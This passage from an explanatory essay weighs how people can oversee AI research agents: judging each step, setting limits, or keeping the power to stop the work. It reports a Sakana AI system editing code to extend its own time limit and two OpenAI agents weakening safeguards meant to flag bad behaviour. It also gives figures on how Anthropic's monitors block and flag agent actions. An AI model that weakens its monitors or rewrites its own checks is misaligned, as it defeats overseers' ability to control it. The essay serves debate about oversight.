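| Each step | What the step does and whether it is justified | |
| The problems and the limits | What the agents can do, how they tend to fail, and whether the limits hold | Knowledge of how the agents reached a result |
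| Whether to stop | When something has gone wrong, and what will happen after they stop | The choice of what the agents do instead |

Judging each step gives people the best chance of noticing a mistake that nobody foresaw. Passi and Singh describe an automated research system from the company Sakana AI, whose experiments had a time limit. When an experiment ran over, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiment faster. Someone who saw only the final result might never have known. But people cannot judge every step of work on the scale of OpenAI's, and the figures on Claude Code suggest that they would do it badly.

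OpenAI's researchers now mostly choose the problems and the limits. OpenAI says that people still set priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy systems. Most questions about the direction of technology arise in these decisions, so people may give up little that matters for direction when they stop judging each step. But Passi and Singh point out that someone who gives an agent a goal also hands over discretion, including the judgement about how to reach it. When biologists write that they "removed outliers", they may have made several decisions that affect the conclusion. If an agent made those decisions, the ministry could receive a figure for the decline in bats without knowing which bats the agent had left out.

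Limits also depend on other machines to enforce them. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives Anthropic's figures for its own agents. In August 2026 they made over a billion decisions, and an automated monitor blocked about one in 47,000 before it took effect. Another monitor flags about 100,000 transcripts a week. People judge only the 50 or so that software ranks as the highest priority, about one in 2,000, though this may be a sensible use of their time. EconoTimes reports, from OpenAI's own account in October, that two agents at the company weakened the safeguards meant to flag bad behaviour.

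People outside the companies are worse placed to set limits. The research group METR had unusual access to Anthropic when it assessed how far AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could share its main conclusions in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. A legislator who wanted to limit this kind of research would have to rely on METR's conclusions without seeing most of that evidence.

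Researchers may not always be the ones who choose the problems. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* argues that the best agents still do poorly when nobody has defined the task for them, and OpenAI's staff criticise their agents' research judgement. But according to The Rundown AI, when the staff discussed ideas behind one recent model, GPT-6 Astra, they credited those ideas to people, whereas they said an agent had helped produce key insights for its successor. Kahn (2026) explains in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that OpenAI aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028, which would set its own research questions with less human input. If OpenAI succeeds, the main power left to people could be to stop the research.

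The power to stop the work requires the least knowledge of it, but is easy to overrate. A passenger who can pull a train's emergency brake cannot choose where the train goes, and she still has to know when to pull the brake.

Stopping one thing may also just move the work elsewhere. In August 2026, OpenAI found early evidence that its Astra model might have critical hacking abilities, and restricted where researchers could run it. Over the following week, the computing power used for one kind of training on models of that class fell by 59%. But researchers switched to other models, which OpenAI calculates made up for about 85% of the fall. The restriction may have contained Astra, as intended, but it hardly reduced the total amount of training. Anthropic's six-week delay in November had a similar weakness, since its competitors could carry on.

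People can choose different levels of involvement for different decisions. The ministry could leave thousands of simulations unread, decide for itself what counts as serious harm and what evidence each stage needs, and keep the power to halt the trials. It should return to judging individual steps at the point where it can no longer stop what follows, which for a low-threshold drive is the release on the mainland. Someone who expects to be held responsible for that step should read the system's reasons in full and check the facts they depend on. At two minutes a page, reading 4,000 pages would take a little over three working weeks.
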